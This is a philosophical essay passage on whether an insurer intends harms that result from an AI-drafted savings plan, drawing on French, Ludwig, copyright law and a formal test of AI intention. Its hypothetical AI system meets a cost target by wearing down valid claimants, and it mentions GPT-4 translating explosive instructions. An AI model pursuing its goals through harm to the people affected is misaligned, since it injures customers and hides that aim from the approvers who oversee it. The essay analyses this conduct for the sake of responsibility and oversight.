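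In both cases the person has not adopted the plan's reasons as their own reasons for acting. The physiotherapist's patient has, because the patient bends the knee in order to strengthen it, which is the plan's reason for the exercise. So has an approver who signs so that abandoned claims will raise the savings to $5 million. This approver has a motive of their own, and we can ask whether they are satisfied with it, whether it fits their values and whether it fits their policies. The theories therefore apply to plans from outside only once the approver has adopted the plan's reasons, and by then the approver already intends the abandonment.

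A person can intend something without the motive being their own in Frankfurt's sense. The unwilling addict finds a dealer, hides the money from his family and keeps the appointment, so he plainly intends to take the drug. Similarly, an approver might despise the savings target and wish they did not care about it, but sign to reach it because a manager is pressing them. They intend the abandonment as a means to the target, even if the motive is not their own.

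Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's claim that origins are irrelevant. Alfred Mele imagines an easygoing philosophy professor whose dean hires brainwashers to give her the values of a workaholic colleague. She wakes up fully satisfied with them, but many people would hesitate to call them hers. An AI system that had learned from thousands of past approvals which arguments win approval might raise a much milder version of this worry, since it would persuade approvers rather than brainwash them. Even if Mele is right that the new values aren't the professor's own, she still intends to write the papers she now works on all night. A manipulated approver could likewise intend an outcome for reasons that are not fully their own.

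### From acquiescence to the plan's reasons

People use "endorse" for several attitudes that have different implications for intention. Suppose several approvers have all seen the breakdown and all sign.

An approver who acquiesces thinks the proposal is probably wrong but signs it because they find arguing with the claims department tiresome. They then stop thinking about it, without deciding whether the fraud controls are worth 1,000 people's money.

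An approver who decides to accept the claimants' loss becomes willing to let them go unpaid for the sake of the controls. This is Rozeboom's deliberate toleration. It is a more settled attitude than acquiescence, and perhaps one the approver has more to answer for. But neither the approver who tolerates the loss nor the one who acquiesces in it signs in order to make the claimants give up.

Another approver might endorse the outcome. They think people who lose their receipts deserve to lose their money, and the forecast pleases them. But they sign because the fraud controls are overdue, and they would have signed just as readily if the forecast had shown nobody giving up, so for them the abandonment is a welcome side effect.

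If the expected loss to careless claimants is the deciding reason to sign, however, the approver signs partly to bring about that loss. The approver then intends the loss for its own sake, which is arguably worse than intending it as a means.

An approver who endorses the reasons for the plan signs because the abandoned claims will bring the savings up to the target. They may still hate that the plan depends on people giving up their claims.

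Whether an approver intends an outcome depends on the part it plays in their reasons for signing, not on how they feel about it. An approver who signs because they need the abandonment intends it even if they hate needing it, while one who is pleased by the forecast but signs for other reasons does not. Their feelings may still matter a great deal to what we think of them.

Endorsing the reasons for a decision can mean judging them correct or acting on them as one's own. An actuary who checks the reasoning may endorse it only as correct, just as a chess player can admire an opponent's combination without wanting it to succeed. Approvers make the predicted outcome part of their own plan only if they share the aim and sign because of the reasoning.

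Even an approver who adopts the whole plan without reservation does not necessarily intend everything it will cause. Strategic Bomber's plan was his own from the start, and the deaths of the children were still a side effect. Adopting someone else's plan cannot give a person more intentions than inventing it would have. Suppose the AI system also forecasts that the document requests will swamp the insurer's call center in March. That is a side effect for anyone who adopts the plan, because nothing in the plan depends on it.

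Someone who adopts another's plan takes on its ends and means, but probably only as far as they understand them. An approver who adopts "whatever the system worked out" has made the plan their own only under a very general description that does not include the abandoned claims.

### Adopting an accident

In copyright law, courts and officials have had to consider whether someone can become the author of an unplanned result by adopting it. In 1951 a US appeals court decided *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*. Alfred Bell had produced mezzotints, a kind of engraving, of old paintings that anyone was free to copy. Catalda then sold color lithographs of the mezzotints, and argued that the mezzotints were mere copies that did not qualify for copyright.

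The court ruled for Alfred Bell because the engravers' versions differed enough from the paintings. It added that accidental differences would also have been enough. An engraver with bad eyesight or poor muscle control, or one startled by a clap of thunder, might produce something new without meaning to. The court wrote that "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it".

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) traces the theory of "authorship by adoption" to this passage. Some people now apply the theory to AI, holding that someone who asks an AI system for a picture and decides to keep the result exercises creative judgment in accepting it. An association of Christian publishers told the Office that a person who keeps entering prompts until the picture is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas. The Authors Guild compared the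 person instead to someone who spins a roulette wheel until they get a result they like. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued that if he walked into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and found one, he would not be its painter.

The Copyright Office agreed with the sceptics that adopting an AI system's output does not in itself give anyone a copyright in it. It also rejected claims based on prompts alone, at least for the systems available in January 2025, because the user supplies ideas and the system determines how to express them. To illustrate, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The resulting picture showed the cat, but also a human hand that the prompt had not mentioned, holding the newspaper. In the Office's view, someone who keeps such a picture has accepted the system's interpretation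 of the prompt but has not authored the picture, and revising the prompt many times only leaves the result to chance again.

The Office objects to users' lack of control over the output, not to its unpredictability. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every splash of paint would land, but he chose the colors and layers and moved his own body to apply them. The Office accepts that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors, and that people can already get protection for their own changes to an AI's output or for a creative arrangement of several outputs.

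Jason Allen is challenging this position in federal court in Colorado. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Allen won a digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney, and he says he spent more than 100 hours on prompts, selection and editing. He cites the thunderclap passage to argue that artists can adopt results outside their control.

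In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers reply that the passage was not part of what the court had to decide, and that it concerns an engraver's own accidental expression. On their reading, it does not let people adopt expression that someone or something else produced, though Allen could probably have registered the picture if he had limited his claim to his own contributions. This is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but it seems a fair reading of the passage, because an engraver whose hand jumps at thunder still makes the mark himself.

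The dispute resembles the difficulty with extending theories of endorsement to an AI's plan. Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his own craving and the engraver adopts their own slip, but Allen and the approver adopt something a machine produced. Even if choosing an AI's picture does not make a person its author, signing an AI's plan could still make its means the person's own, because authorship in copyright and intention are different relations.

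Authorship depends on who originated the expression in a work, while intention depends on what someone acts to bring about. The engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder is the author of the resulting line but did not intend to draw it, and adopting the line later does not change that. Allen, by contrast, surely intended to enter that particular picture in the competition, whether or not he is its author.

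Copyright law also has its own reasons for being strict. It determines who may stop others from copying a work, and the legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom the Copyright Office quotes, warn that authorship by adoption would in effect give people rights over ideas. A legislature could change the rules without changing what anyone had intended. Under the present rules, some pictures have no author. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it appears settled that an AI cannot be the recognized author of a copyrighted work, now that the Supreme Court has declined to hear a case on the question.

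Control over the details matters less for intention than for authorship. The Copyright Office cites a case in which a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a set of maps. The court counted the man as the author because the printer only carried out his instructions. The insurer's managers gave their AI system only a savings target, so they would be unlikely to count as having authored its proposal. They still intend to save $5 million, and an approver can intend the abandonment without having written any of the plan.

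## How a signature becomes an act of the organization

An approver can adopt every part of an AI system's plan without making it the insurer's plan. Something has to connect one employee's click to a company where most people never hear of the proposal. The obvious candidate is the insurer's rules about who may decide what. The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known account of how such rules work in a 1979 paper, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. On a rival account, the approver is more like a spokesperson. The two accounts usually give the same answer about what an organization has done, but they can differ on what it has done intentionally.

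### French's internal decision structure

French wanted to show that corporations can be morally responsible for events. According to *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander* (Hasnas, 2012), he set two conditions. The corporation must have caused the event, and either it intended what it did or the event was the direct result of something it did intentionally. French described what he called the corporate internal decision structure to explain how a corporation could intend anything.

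One part of this structure is the organizational chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom. The other part is a set of recognition rules that the corporation uses to identify a decision as its own. French borrowed the idea of recognition rules from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency* give French's comparison with chess, in which the chart is like the list of pieces and the recognition rules are like the rules for how each piece may move.

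Some recognition rules concern procedure: they specify who must agree to a decision, and often require a higher level of the organization to ratify what a lower level has worked out. In the claims case, the procedural rule is that a savings measure takes effect when the approver signs it. Other recognition rules concern policy. French thought that every corporation has a general policy, which one executive he quotes called its "basic belief", and that a decision must fit this policy as well as follow the procedure.

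French holds that when a decision satisfies the rules, we can redescribe what certain people did as something the corporation did. An executive's raising a hand can also be the corporation's entering a market. The rules let us describe this one event in both ways, so the executive's act does not cause the corporation's act. Similarly, under the insurer's rules, the approver's click is the insurer's decision on the document requests, not a cause of that decision.

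French also uses corporate policy to explain how a corporation's decision can be intentional. If the decision fits the insurer's policy, we can describe the insurer as having acted for its own reasons, namely a corporate desire to cut costs and a corporate belief that asking for more documents will cut them.

### Gulf Oil's three executives

French's main example is about the Gulf Oil Corporation. Three executives have to decide whether Gulf will join a uranium cartel, using factual reports, contingency plans, financial estimates and legal opinions from their subordinates. Some subordinates may have had private reasons for slanting a report, but French expects those reasons to be diluted because so many people have worked on the papers. The executives vote unanimously to join. Gulf's rules treat a unanimous vote by people in their positions as a decision by Gulf, and joining fits Gulf's policy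 of increasing its profits. So Gulf has intentionally decided to join the cartel.

French thinks this is true whatever the executives' own reasons are. One may have voted yes because of a bribe, and another for no reason, but Gulf still has a reason, which is to limit competition and pay its shareholders more.

French's view is partly right. If a director votes for a merger in order to get home for dinner, we don't conclude that the company merged for that reason. But the example also shows how little his view requires anyone in the company to believe or intend.

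Suppose the papers come from an AI system instead. It gathers the facts, drafts the plan, estimates the savings and checks the law. The approver, with sixty proposals in the queue, signs without reading any of it. The right person has signed and the measure fits the insurer's policy of cutting costs, so by French's test the insurer has intentionally introduced the document requests to save money. But the approver had no such purpose, and there were no subordinates who had one. The managers wanted to save $5 million but had never heard of the document requests. Under French's test, then, the insurer can intend to introduce this particular measure when no human there intended to.

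French might not have welcomed this result. In the passage that Hasnas quotes, French writes that the structure accomplishes a "subordination and synthesis of the intentions and acts of various biological persons", and an unread AI report leaves very little to synthesize. He could have required at least one human to contribute a relevant intention, but this would fit badly with his claim that Gulf has its reasons even if the people voting have none.

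Patricia Werhane raised a similar problem in 1985 by imagining Robotron, a company run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron has everything French's structure requires, but Werhane denied that it is a moral agent and concluded that French's conditions are too weak. Ouyang and Shiner (1995), in *Organizations and Agency*, reply that Werhane misread French, who was using Donald Davidson's thin notion of agency. On Davidson's definition, someone is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. This definition concerns which sentences about agency are true and implies nothing about an inner life, so Robotron could be an agent in this sense without being a moral person. An insurer that still requires a human signature differs from Robotron, but perhaps not by much if nobody reads what they sign.

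Michael Keeley accepted that we can use a decision structure to identify what an organization does but denied that we can use it to identify what the organization intends. As Ouyang and Shiner explain, Keeley distinguished the goals people have for an organization from the organization's own goals and from the results it produces. We can observe people's goals for the insurer and the results it produces, but Keeley thought we have no way to identify goals of its own. In the claims case, the $5 million target is a goal the managers have for the insurer, and the abandoned claims are a result.

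Ouyang and Shiner answer that Keeley, like Werhane, had a stronger notion of intention in mind than French did. This seems a fair defense of French, but it makes the conclusion less interesting. A claimant who asks whether the insurer *meant* people to give up probably wants to know more than whether some description of its conduct includes the word "intentionally".

French later changed his account. By 1996, Hasnas reports, he had accepted that corporations cannot literally have desires or beliefs, and argued that to intend something is to plan to do it. A corporation's decision structure can produce plans that differ from those of the people who work there. On this version, the document that the approver signs matters much more, because it is the most obvious place to look for the insurer's plan. This leaves open whether the AI system's own aims become part of that plan when the approver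 signs.

### Whether the test covers side effects

French's example concerns a decision, but the claims case concerns one of a decision's effects. Gulf really did belong to a uranium cartel, which gives us a comparison. Time's *Energy* discussed the resulting lawsuits and the possibility that the cartel had pushed up American prices. It mentioned some 30 million people and businesses that were paying more for electricity because nuclear power companies were paying more for uranium.

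Suppose the cartel raised uranium prices. Raising prices is the purpose of a cartel, so Gulf surely intended the increase if it joined willingly. The higher electricity bills were a further effect, from which Gulf gained nothing. Did Gulf also raise those bills intentionally?

If an effect only has to be consistent with corporate policy to count as intentional, then Gulf intentionally caused high electricity bills, since they are consistent with its policy of increasing profits. But almost any effect is consistent with that policy. By the same standard, a company that builds a new headquarters would intentionally cause the traffic jams outside it, unless it had a policy against causing them.

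A stricter reading is more plausible. French wrote that a corporate act has to be "consistent with the implementation of established corporate policy", which suggests that the act should help carry out the policy. We could apply the same standard to effects and say that the corporation intends an effect only if it serves the policy. The electricity bills would then be a side effect for Gulf, and the overloaded call center that the AI system forecasts for March would be a side effect for the insurer.

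The abandoned claims are different, because each saves the insurer $4,000. If the insurer's policy is simply to cut costs, the abandoned claims serve it as well as the fraud controls do. French's test then seems to imply that the insurer intends them.

But an agent can gain from an effect without acting to bring it about. For an approver, an offer like the phone line for honest claimants could reveal the difference. French's test has no equivalent for a corporation, because it determines a corporation's reasons only by their fit with policy. An insurer that wants the fraud controls and happens to profit from the abandoned claims could have the same organization chart and general policy as one that wants the claims abandoned.

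If reaching the $5 million target is itself part of the insurer's policy, the document requests implement that policy only if at least 750 people with valid claims give up. This is the best argument from French's account for saying that the insurer intends the abandonment. But French had in mind a lasting general policy of the kind a company states in its charter and annual reports, and a savings target for one department looks minor by comparison.

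French may not need the insurer to have intended the abandonment in order to hold it responsible. Ouyang and Shiner use the example of Jo, who means to pour away what is in a cup and thereby pours away somebody's coffee. On Davidson's definition, Jo is the agent of the coffee's loss, because emptying the cup was intentional. In the same way, if the insurer intentionally sent the document requests and they made people give up, then it cost those people their money. French's condition for responsibility also allows for events that are the direct result of an intentional act. (One could argue about "direct", since each claimant decides to give up, but wearing people down is how the requests work.)

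### Acting through a proxy

French redescribes people's acts as the acts of a further agent, the corporation. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) instead uses the idea that what one person or group does can count, under the right conditions, as something another has done. For example, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. The treaty is a useful comparison for the claims case because senators vote on a text that other people negotiated.

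Ludwig does not believe in group agents over and above their members, so he has to explain how a group can do something when only one person seems to have acted. In a 2014 paper, he does this using the example of a spokesperson. People can create a role by following a rule about what counts as what, much as chess players make pushing a piece of wood count as attacking a queen. The members of a group can follow a rule that a certain person's statements, in the right setting, count as the group's announcements. Only the spokesperson speaks, but everyone who keeps up the arrangement contributes to the announcement, so the members make it together and no extra agent is needed.

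One objection is that spokespersons often decide for themselves what to say, and the members may not know about it until they see the news. It is hard to see how a statement that most members have never heard could express their agency.

Ludwig replies that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. If a group leaves the details to its proxy, what the proxy does may be the group's act without being intentional under a description that includes those details. Suppose a table of friends lets one of them order for everybody, and he orders squid, so the table has ordered squid. The others intentionally ordered dinner, and intentionally ordered whatever their friend chose, but they did not intentionally order squid.

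The approver is a proxy of this kind. The insurer gave the approver authority over savings measures, so it has introduced the document requests, and it has intentionally introduced whatever savings measures the approver signed. But it has intentionally made 1,000 people with valid claims give up only if the people who gave the approver this authority had something like that in mind.

The AI system's role in this example is like a speechwriter's. Its proposals have no effect until someone signs them, so it is not the insurer's proxy. A spokesperson who reads out a speech without taking in the words has still made an announcement for the company, and an approver who signs without reading has still approved the requests for the insurer. The case would be harder if the insurer let the system send the requests itself, because a proxy in Ludwig's sense acts intentionally on someone else's behalf,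 and people disagree about whether software can do that.

### The two verdicts on the insurer

If the document requests fit the insurer's policy, French and Ludwig would agree that the insurer acted when the approver signed. They would also agree that it did not act when the clerk with a grudge borrowed a manager's password, because the clerk lacked both the position that French's procedural rules require and the authority that Ludwig's proxies need. They differ over whether the insurer intentionally made people with valid claims give up. The table uses the stricter reading of French's test, which requires an effect to serve the insurer's policy.

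| The facts | French | Ludwig |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is to cut costs, and the approver thinks the savings come from fraud | Probably yes | No |
| The policy is to cut costs, and the approver signs without reading | Probably yes | No |
| The policy is to cut costs, and the approver signs so that people will give up | Probably yes | Not for that reason alone |
| The policy is to cut costs only by refusing claims that are not valid | No | No |
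| Managers tell approvers to favor measures that make valid claimants give up | Yes, if this is settled policy | Yes |

The approver's state of mind makes little difference. French's answer depends on the insurer's policy, so it stays the same whether the approver is misinformed, inattentive or malicious. Ludwig's answer depends on what people intended when they gave the approver authority. Even an approver who signs to make claimants give up does not thereby make this the insurer's intention. Similarly, a friend who orders squid for the table because of a grudge against someone there does not make the whole table spiteful.

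Ludwig's answer seems better for the claims case as described. Nearly every company wants to cut costs, and it would be strange if this alone meant that a company intentionally causes every harm that saves it money.

French's account does better with an insurer whose practices have changed gradually. Its approvers might have spent ten years signing one tiresome requirement after another, with promotions going to those whose departments saved the most, though nobody ever wrote or said that valid claimants should give up. Such an insurer might well have a policy of wearing people down. On Ludwig's account, we would have to look for individuals who intended that policy, and we might find none.

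On Ludwig's account, managers can also easily avoid intending anything unpleasant by setting a target, delegating the details, and taking care not to ask about them. The abandonment may then not be intentional under that description, but the managers can still be criticized for giving someone such wide discretion and not asking how that person used it.

### Illegal acts

John Danley objected that under French's rules, a corporation could never commit an illegal act. According to lecture notes on Danley's reply to French, also called *Corporate Moral Agency*, his argument is that the decision structure includes the corporation's charter, which normally permits only lawful business. If an act must fit the charter to be corporate, an illegal act is never corporate, and only the individuals involved have broken the law.

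French's own example makes this especially awkward. According to Time, Gulf could face antitrust prosecution if it had joined the cartel willingly and helped push up American prices. American courts also convicted Gulf and other corporations of making illegal political contributions. It would be odd if a philosophical theory of corporate action implied that none of this was possible.

The objection applies to harmful policies as well as illegal ones. If published principles determine a company's policy, the company could avoid being judged to have bad intentions by publishing good principles. An insurer's principles, for example, will certainly include paying valid claims. A measure that stops valid claimants from getting their money would then violate the insurer's policy, and by French's test the insurer would not have introduced it intentionally.

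French can reply that a corporation's policy includes the precedents it has set as well as the documents it has published. If the insurer has approved many measures of this kind and rewarded the people who proposed them, this is its policy, even if its brochure promises something else. Danley had an answer to this. He thought that the official structure does not reflect how corporations really make decisions, but that a structure which did would only record what people in the corporation do, and so would no longer be a standard for separating corporate acts from other acts.

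Danley's answer goes too far. A language consists only of what its speakers do, yet individual speakers still make mistakes in it. Likewise, an insurer's practice can be a standard for judging single decisions, and a manager who quietly diverts money to a cousin has departed from it. But French does have trouble with a corporation's *first* illegal decision, which has no precedent and which the charter forbids.

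French could deal with that case by loosening the account so that following the procedure is enough to make a decision the corporation's, and fit with policy matters only to whether the decision was intentional. A corporation could then commit a first illegal act. But French still couldn't easily say that it did so intentionally, and many serious crimes require intent.

It also helps that one act can be described in many ways. Gulf could intentionally join a cartel because joining fits its policy of increasing profits, even if joining is illegal and Gulf has no policy of breaking the law. The insurer's document requests could likewise be intentional even if they turned out to be unlawful. This works less well for a scheme that everyone involved knows from the start is a fraud, because they think of it as fraud and the charter excludes it under that description.

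Danley also accused French of changing the meaning of "intend". He argued that if we say a corporation intends something because it has a certain structure, we could end up saying the same of plants, animals and machines, such as a chess computer. He meant this to sound absurd, but it sounds less absurd now that a machine can draft an insurer's savings plan, and List is willing to treat some AI systems as agents in a minimal sense. Part of Danley's point still holds, though. He thought a corporation was more like a machine than an organism, and that we should direct our concern at the people who design and operate it. If a company can meet French's test for intention when no human in it had that intention, Danley could fairly say that we have learned something about the company but still need to talk to the people who run it.

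### Management or the whole company

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) grants for the sake of argument that some groups have their own beliefs and intentions, but he doubts that a large corporation is ever one of them. He thinks that what French, Pettit and Bratman (in his work on institutions) identify as a corporate agent is the corporation's management, or several groups of managers and the people they enlist.

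He compares a corporation with a ship on which three pirates have enslaved the crew. The pirates agree to turn south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew are scrubbing the deck. The three pirates may be a group agent, but the crew had no part in the decision and authorized nobody to make it, so it would be wrong to say that everyone on board turned the ship. Similarly, Volkswagen's managers and engineers fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests, while most of the company's employees were installing windshields or serving lunch and knew nothing about it.

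French might answer that the employees are on Volkswagen's organizational chart. Strudler replies that charts are easy to draw. He could draw one that lists Boris Johnson, the reader and himself as members of an organization whose policies allow him to commit a crime. If he then painted graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three of them would not have done it together.

He also imagines Gustav, an arborist who trims Volkswagen's trees as an employee, loses the job, and then trims the same trees as a contractor. If French uses employment to decide whose acts are Volkswagen's, the trimming stops being Volkswagen's act when Gustav becomes a contractor, which looks arbitrary.

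Strudler thinks that if French's defenders accept that the agent is just management, the idea of corporate agency is redundant, because blaming the corporation adds nothing to blaming the managers. It would add something only if the corporation included its ordinary employees, and they have not joined in management's decisions. A Volkswagen electrician agrees to follow orders about wiring, but not to stand behind whatever the executives decide about emissions. The electrician also has no authority over emissions decisions to hand over to anyone.

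This is a problem for Ludwig as well as for French. If the insurer's act is something its members do together through a proxy, we need to know who the members are. The staff who answer the insurer's phones may know that the approver's signature binds the company, but as Strudler points out, a stranger can know that too. A defender of Ludwig might say that people keep up an arrangement by acting on it, as the staff do when they send out the requests because the approver has signed. But keeping up an arrangement requires much less than endorsing it, and it is far from clear whether it is enough to make the staff participants in the insurer's decision, particularly if they need the job.

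The graffiti example is a weaker objection in the insurer's case, because nobody treats Strudler's chart as a reason to do anything, whereas people at the insurer act on the approver's signature every day. Gustav's case is not a strong objection either, at least to claims about signatures. If the insurer rented its AI system from a software company, the system would be an outside contractor like Gustav, but its proposal would still become the insurer's decision only when the approver signed it.

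Other philosophers reject Strudler's assumption that a corporate agent would have to consist of its people. Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, argue that corporate agents emerge from individuals together with rules and a complex internal organization. They begin by observing that people speak, behave and theorize as if they trusted corporations, and that theories of trust generally require whoever we trust to be a moral agent. On this view, the electrician's lack of commitment matters less, because the rules are part of the agent. People may be wrong to trust corporations in that way, and Strudler accepts that his view conflicts with common sense. Hess (2023), in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, rejects the related charge that believers in corporate agents count the members' intentions twice. She thinks people make this charge because they ignore what kind of thing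 a corporate agent is.

The claims case raises a difficulty for the redundancy argument. At Volkswagen, some managers knew about the cheating devices, so blaming the company may well add nothing to blaming them. At the insurer, the approver thought the savings came from fraud, and the managers had only asked for $5 million. If French is right that the insurer still intended the abandonment, the insurer had an intention that its management did not, so attributing it to the insurer isn't redundant.

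Strudler could reply that nobody intended the abandonment in this case, and that French's test obscures this. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in an article on whether robots can bear responsibility, deny, as List does, that a corporation must be responsible whenever no human is. If the insurer had a record of rewarding this kind of saving, that would be better evidence of what it intended.

French's 1984 book offers another way to hold companies in this position responsible, which is to also consider how they respond once they learn of the harm. Strudler would rather stop prosecuting corporations altogether, but he does not want them to keep the money. He proposes that when managers commit crimes in the course of their work, payment may come from the corporation's funds, because shareholders accept some risk of this when they invest. If someone at the insurer had committed a crime, the 1,000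 claimants could get their $4,000 each without anyone having to decide whether the insurer had intentions.

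## Whether the purpose in the AI's plan becomes the organization's purpose

On French's later view, to intend something is to plan to do it, so whether the insurer intended claims to be abandoned depends on what its plan was. That could be the plan in the AI system's calculation, where the $4 million from abandoned claims is a means of reaching the target, or the plan as the approver understood it, where the abandonment is only a side effect. A critic of the insurer will rely on the first and the insurer's lawyers on the second.

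The critic has to show that the AI system was aiming at the abandonment, which some philosophers think no software could do, and that the system's aim was also the insurer's.

### How an AI system can intend something

In the functional sense, an intention is whatever plays a certain part in producing a choice, whether or not anyone is conscious of it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome certain to happen anyway, some other action would be just as good for the agent.

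In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurance money were coming anyway, Bob would rather keep his garage, so he intends to collect it. If Alice's car were doomed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. (With Duff's failure test we imagine that the outcome does not occur, and here we imagine getting it for free.)

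The formal version compares the policy an agent follows with alternatives it could have followed. We take a set of outcomes, *Y*, and hold them as they would be under the chosen policy while the agent follows an alternative instead. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if, for some alternative,

value of the chosen policy ≤ value of the alternative with *Y* guaranteed

and no smaller set would do. "Value" here means expected utility, calculated from the agent's own goals and its own model of the world. The requirement that no smaller set would do keeps side effects out, since otherwise we could add Alice's car to the insurance money and call both intended.

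Suppose the AI system could have proposed a narrower procedure that would stop $1.2 million of fraud and drive no one away. The system's goal is to save at least $5 million, so we can score a procedure 1 if it reaches that target and 0 if it doesn't. The actual proposal scores 1 and the narrower procedure scores 0. If we guarantee that the 1,000 valid claims will lapse under either procedure, the narrower one saves $5.2 million and scores 1, the same as the proposal. No smaller set of guaranteed outcomes would make the two equal, because the narrower procedure scores 0 when nothing is guaranteed, so the system intends the valid claims to be abandoned.

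If the managers had instead told the system to stop at least $1.5 million of fraud, the same proposal would succeed, because it stops $2 million. The narrower procedure would fail even with a guaranteed $4 million from lapsed valid claims. In that case, the system would not intend the abandonment of valid claims, although it would propose the same letters to the same people.

| The system's goal | Proposal | Narrower procedure | Narrower procedure with the abandonment guaranteed | Does the system intend the abandonment? |
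|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save at least $5 million | $6 million, succeeds | $1.2 million, fails | $5.2 million, succeeds | Yes |
| Stop at least $1.5 million of fraud | $2 million, succeeds | $1.2 million, fails | $1.2 million, fails | No |
| Save as much as possible | $6 million | $1.2 million | $5.2 million, still worse than the proposal | Yes, together with stopping fraud |

The last row requires the provision for sets of outcomes. If only the abandonment is guaranteed, the narrower procedure is still worth $0.8 million less than the proposed one. If the $2 million from fraud is guaranteed as well, the two are worth the same. The system then has two reasons for its proposal, and neither is sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues compare this to someone who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep the money if giving achieved only one of these.

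Some of the results depend on which alternative we compare the proposal with. If the alternative is the narrower procedure, the $5 million system does not intend to stop fraud, because the abandonment alone closes the gap. That sounds wrong. If the alternative is to do nothing, the guaranteed $4 million falls short and the system needs both sources of savings, so it intends both. It intends the abandonment in either case. A system with the fraud target would not intend the abandonment under any alternative, because a valid claimant's giving up does nothing to stop fraud. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something it values.

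The definition also excludes anything that would have happened whatever the agent did. If one of the 1,000 has moved abroad and stopped opening letters, the system does not intentionally cause that person to give up.

The same definition gives the opposite answer for the approver. The approver believes that all $6 million comes from fraud, so in the approver's model of the world the abandonment contributes nothing to the target. Ward and colleagues use a familiar philosophical example to show why beliefs matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him that way.

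### Finding out what a system intends

An insurer can watch what its system does when circumstances change, even if it cannot inspect the system's model of the world. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, now a very old model, by telling it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but continued when the user said "apple". The insurer could tell its system that 1,000 valid claims will lapse under any procedure, and see whether it switches to the narrower procedure.

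A system that didn't switch might still have intended the outcome. Once the $4 million is guaranteed, both procedures reach the target, so an indifferent system might keep its original proposal. Ward and colleagues prove that judging intention from behavior gives the same answer as their definition only for a system that chooses optimally however its circumstances change, and that switches unless its first choice is strictly better. They say it is unclear how far language models meet the first condition.

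A switch could also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. This might mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the word may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a message about valid claims could make the insurer's system gentler just by drawing its attention to the claimants. The insurer would do better to vary the wording and repeat the test than to rely on one reply.

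### Whether such a purpose is real

A sceptic may accept these calculations but deny that software has purposes. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes two versions of this view. Velasquez, writing about corporations, distinguishes intentions that literally exist in a conscious mind from those we attribute to something "as if" it had a mind. Enactivist philosophers hold that an agent has to maintain itself as a living thing does, by norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, and some of them conclude that current language models are not agents. The insurer's system has nothing of its own at stake in the $5 million, but it could still be an agent by List's conditions, which require neither consciousness nor life.

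This dispute has limited bearing on the insurer's case, because Velasquez's objection applies to the insurer too. If firms have only as-if intentions, we can still ask whether the system's as-if purpose becomes the firm's, and lawyers may need an answer. Anyone who thinks the insurer literally has goals cannot dismiss the system's goals merely because software isn't conscious, since the insurer isn't conscious either. The insurer does have conscious members, but none of them had the abandonment in mind as a means.

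### The AI as part of the insurer's mind

One way to connect the system's purpose to the insurer is to treat the system as part of the insurer's mind. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis worries that corporations could escape more and more liability by handing decisions to algorithms, because the law defines corporate misconduct in terms of what employees do. To address this, Diamantis borrows the philosophical thesis that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking, so a person's mind can extend to a rolodex or a calculator. A corporation's mind could then extend to the algorithms that do much of its thinking.

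This is plausible for what the insurer knows, because the breakdown is in its own system and is at least as easy to retrieve as a letter in its filing cabinets. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) uses the same idea to develop formal measures of corporate knowledge. But a rolodex stores information and a calculator does sums, and neither has a purpose that its owner could acquire, so it takes more argument to show that the AI's purpose becomes the insurer's.

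List provides some of that argument by suggesting that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a committee of employees had designed the document requests to make valid claimants give up, many people would say that the insurer had that purpose, even if an executive signed the proposal without seeing the committee's arithmetic. If the insurer's agency depends on how its parts work together, replacing the committee with software that does the same job shouldn't remove the purpose.

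List also holds that a sufficiently autonomous AI system is a new agent, as distinct from its owners and operators as an adult is from their parents. We don't attribute a grown child's aims to the parents, so perhaps we shouldn't attribute the system's aims to the insurer. But the committee's members were also separate agents, and their work could still be part of the insurer's thinking, so being a separate agent doesn't prevent the system's work from being part of it too.

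We could also apply Ward and colleagues' test to the insurer as a whole. If the $4 million were certain anyway, the system might propose the narrower procedure, the approver would presumably sign it, and the insurer would never send the burdensome letters. By that test, the insurer intends the abandonment even though the approver does not. The phone line for honest claimants is evidence against that conclusion, because the approver would accept it at once and so defeat the system's plan.

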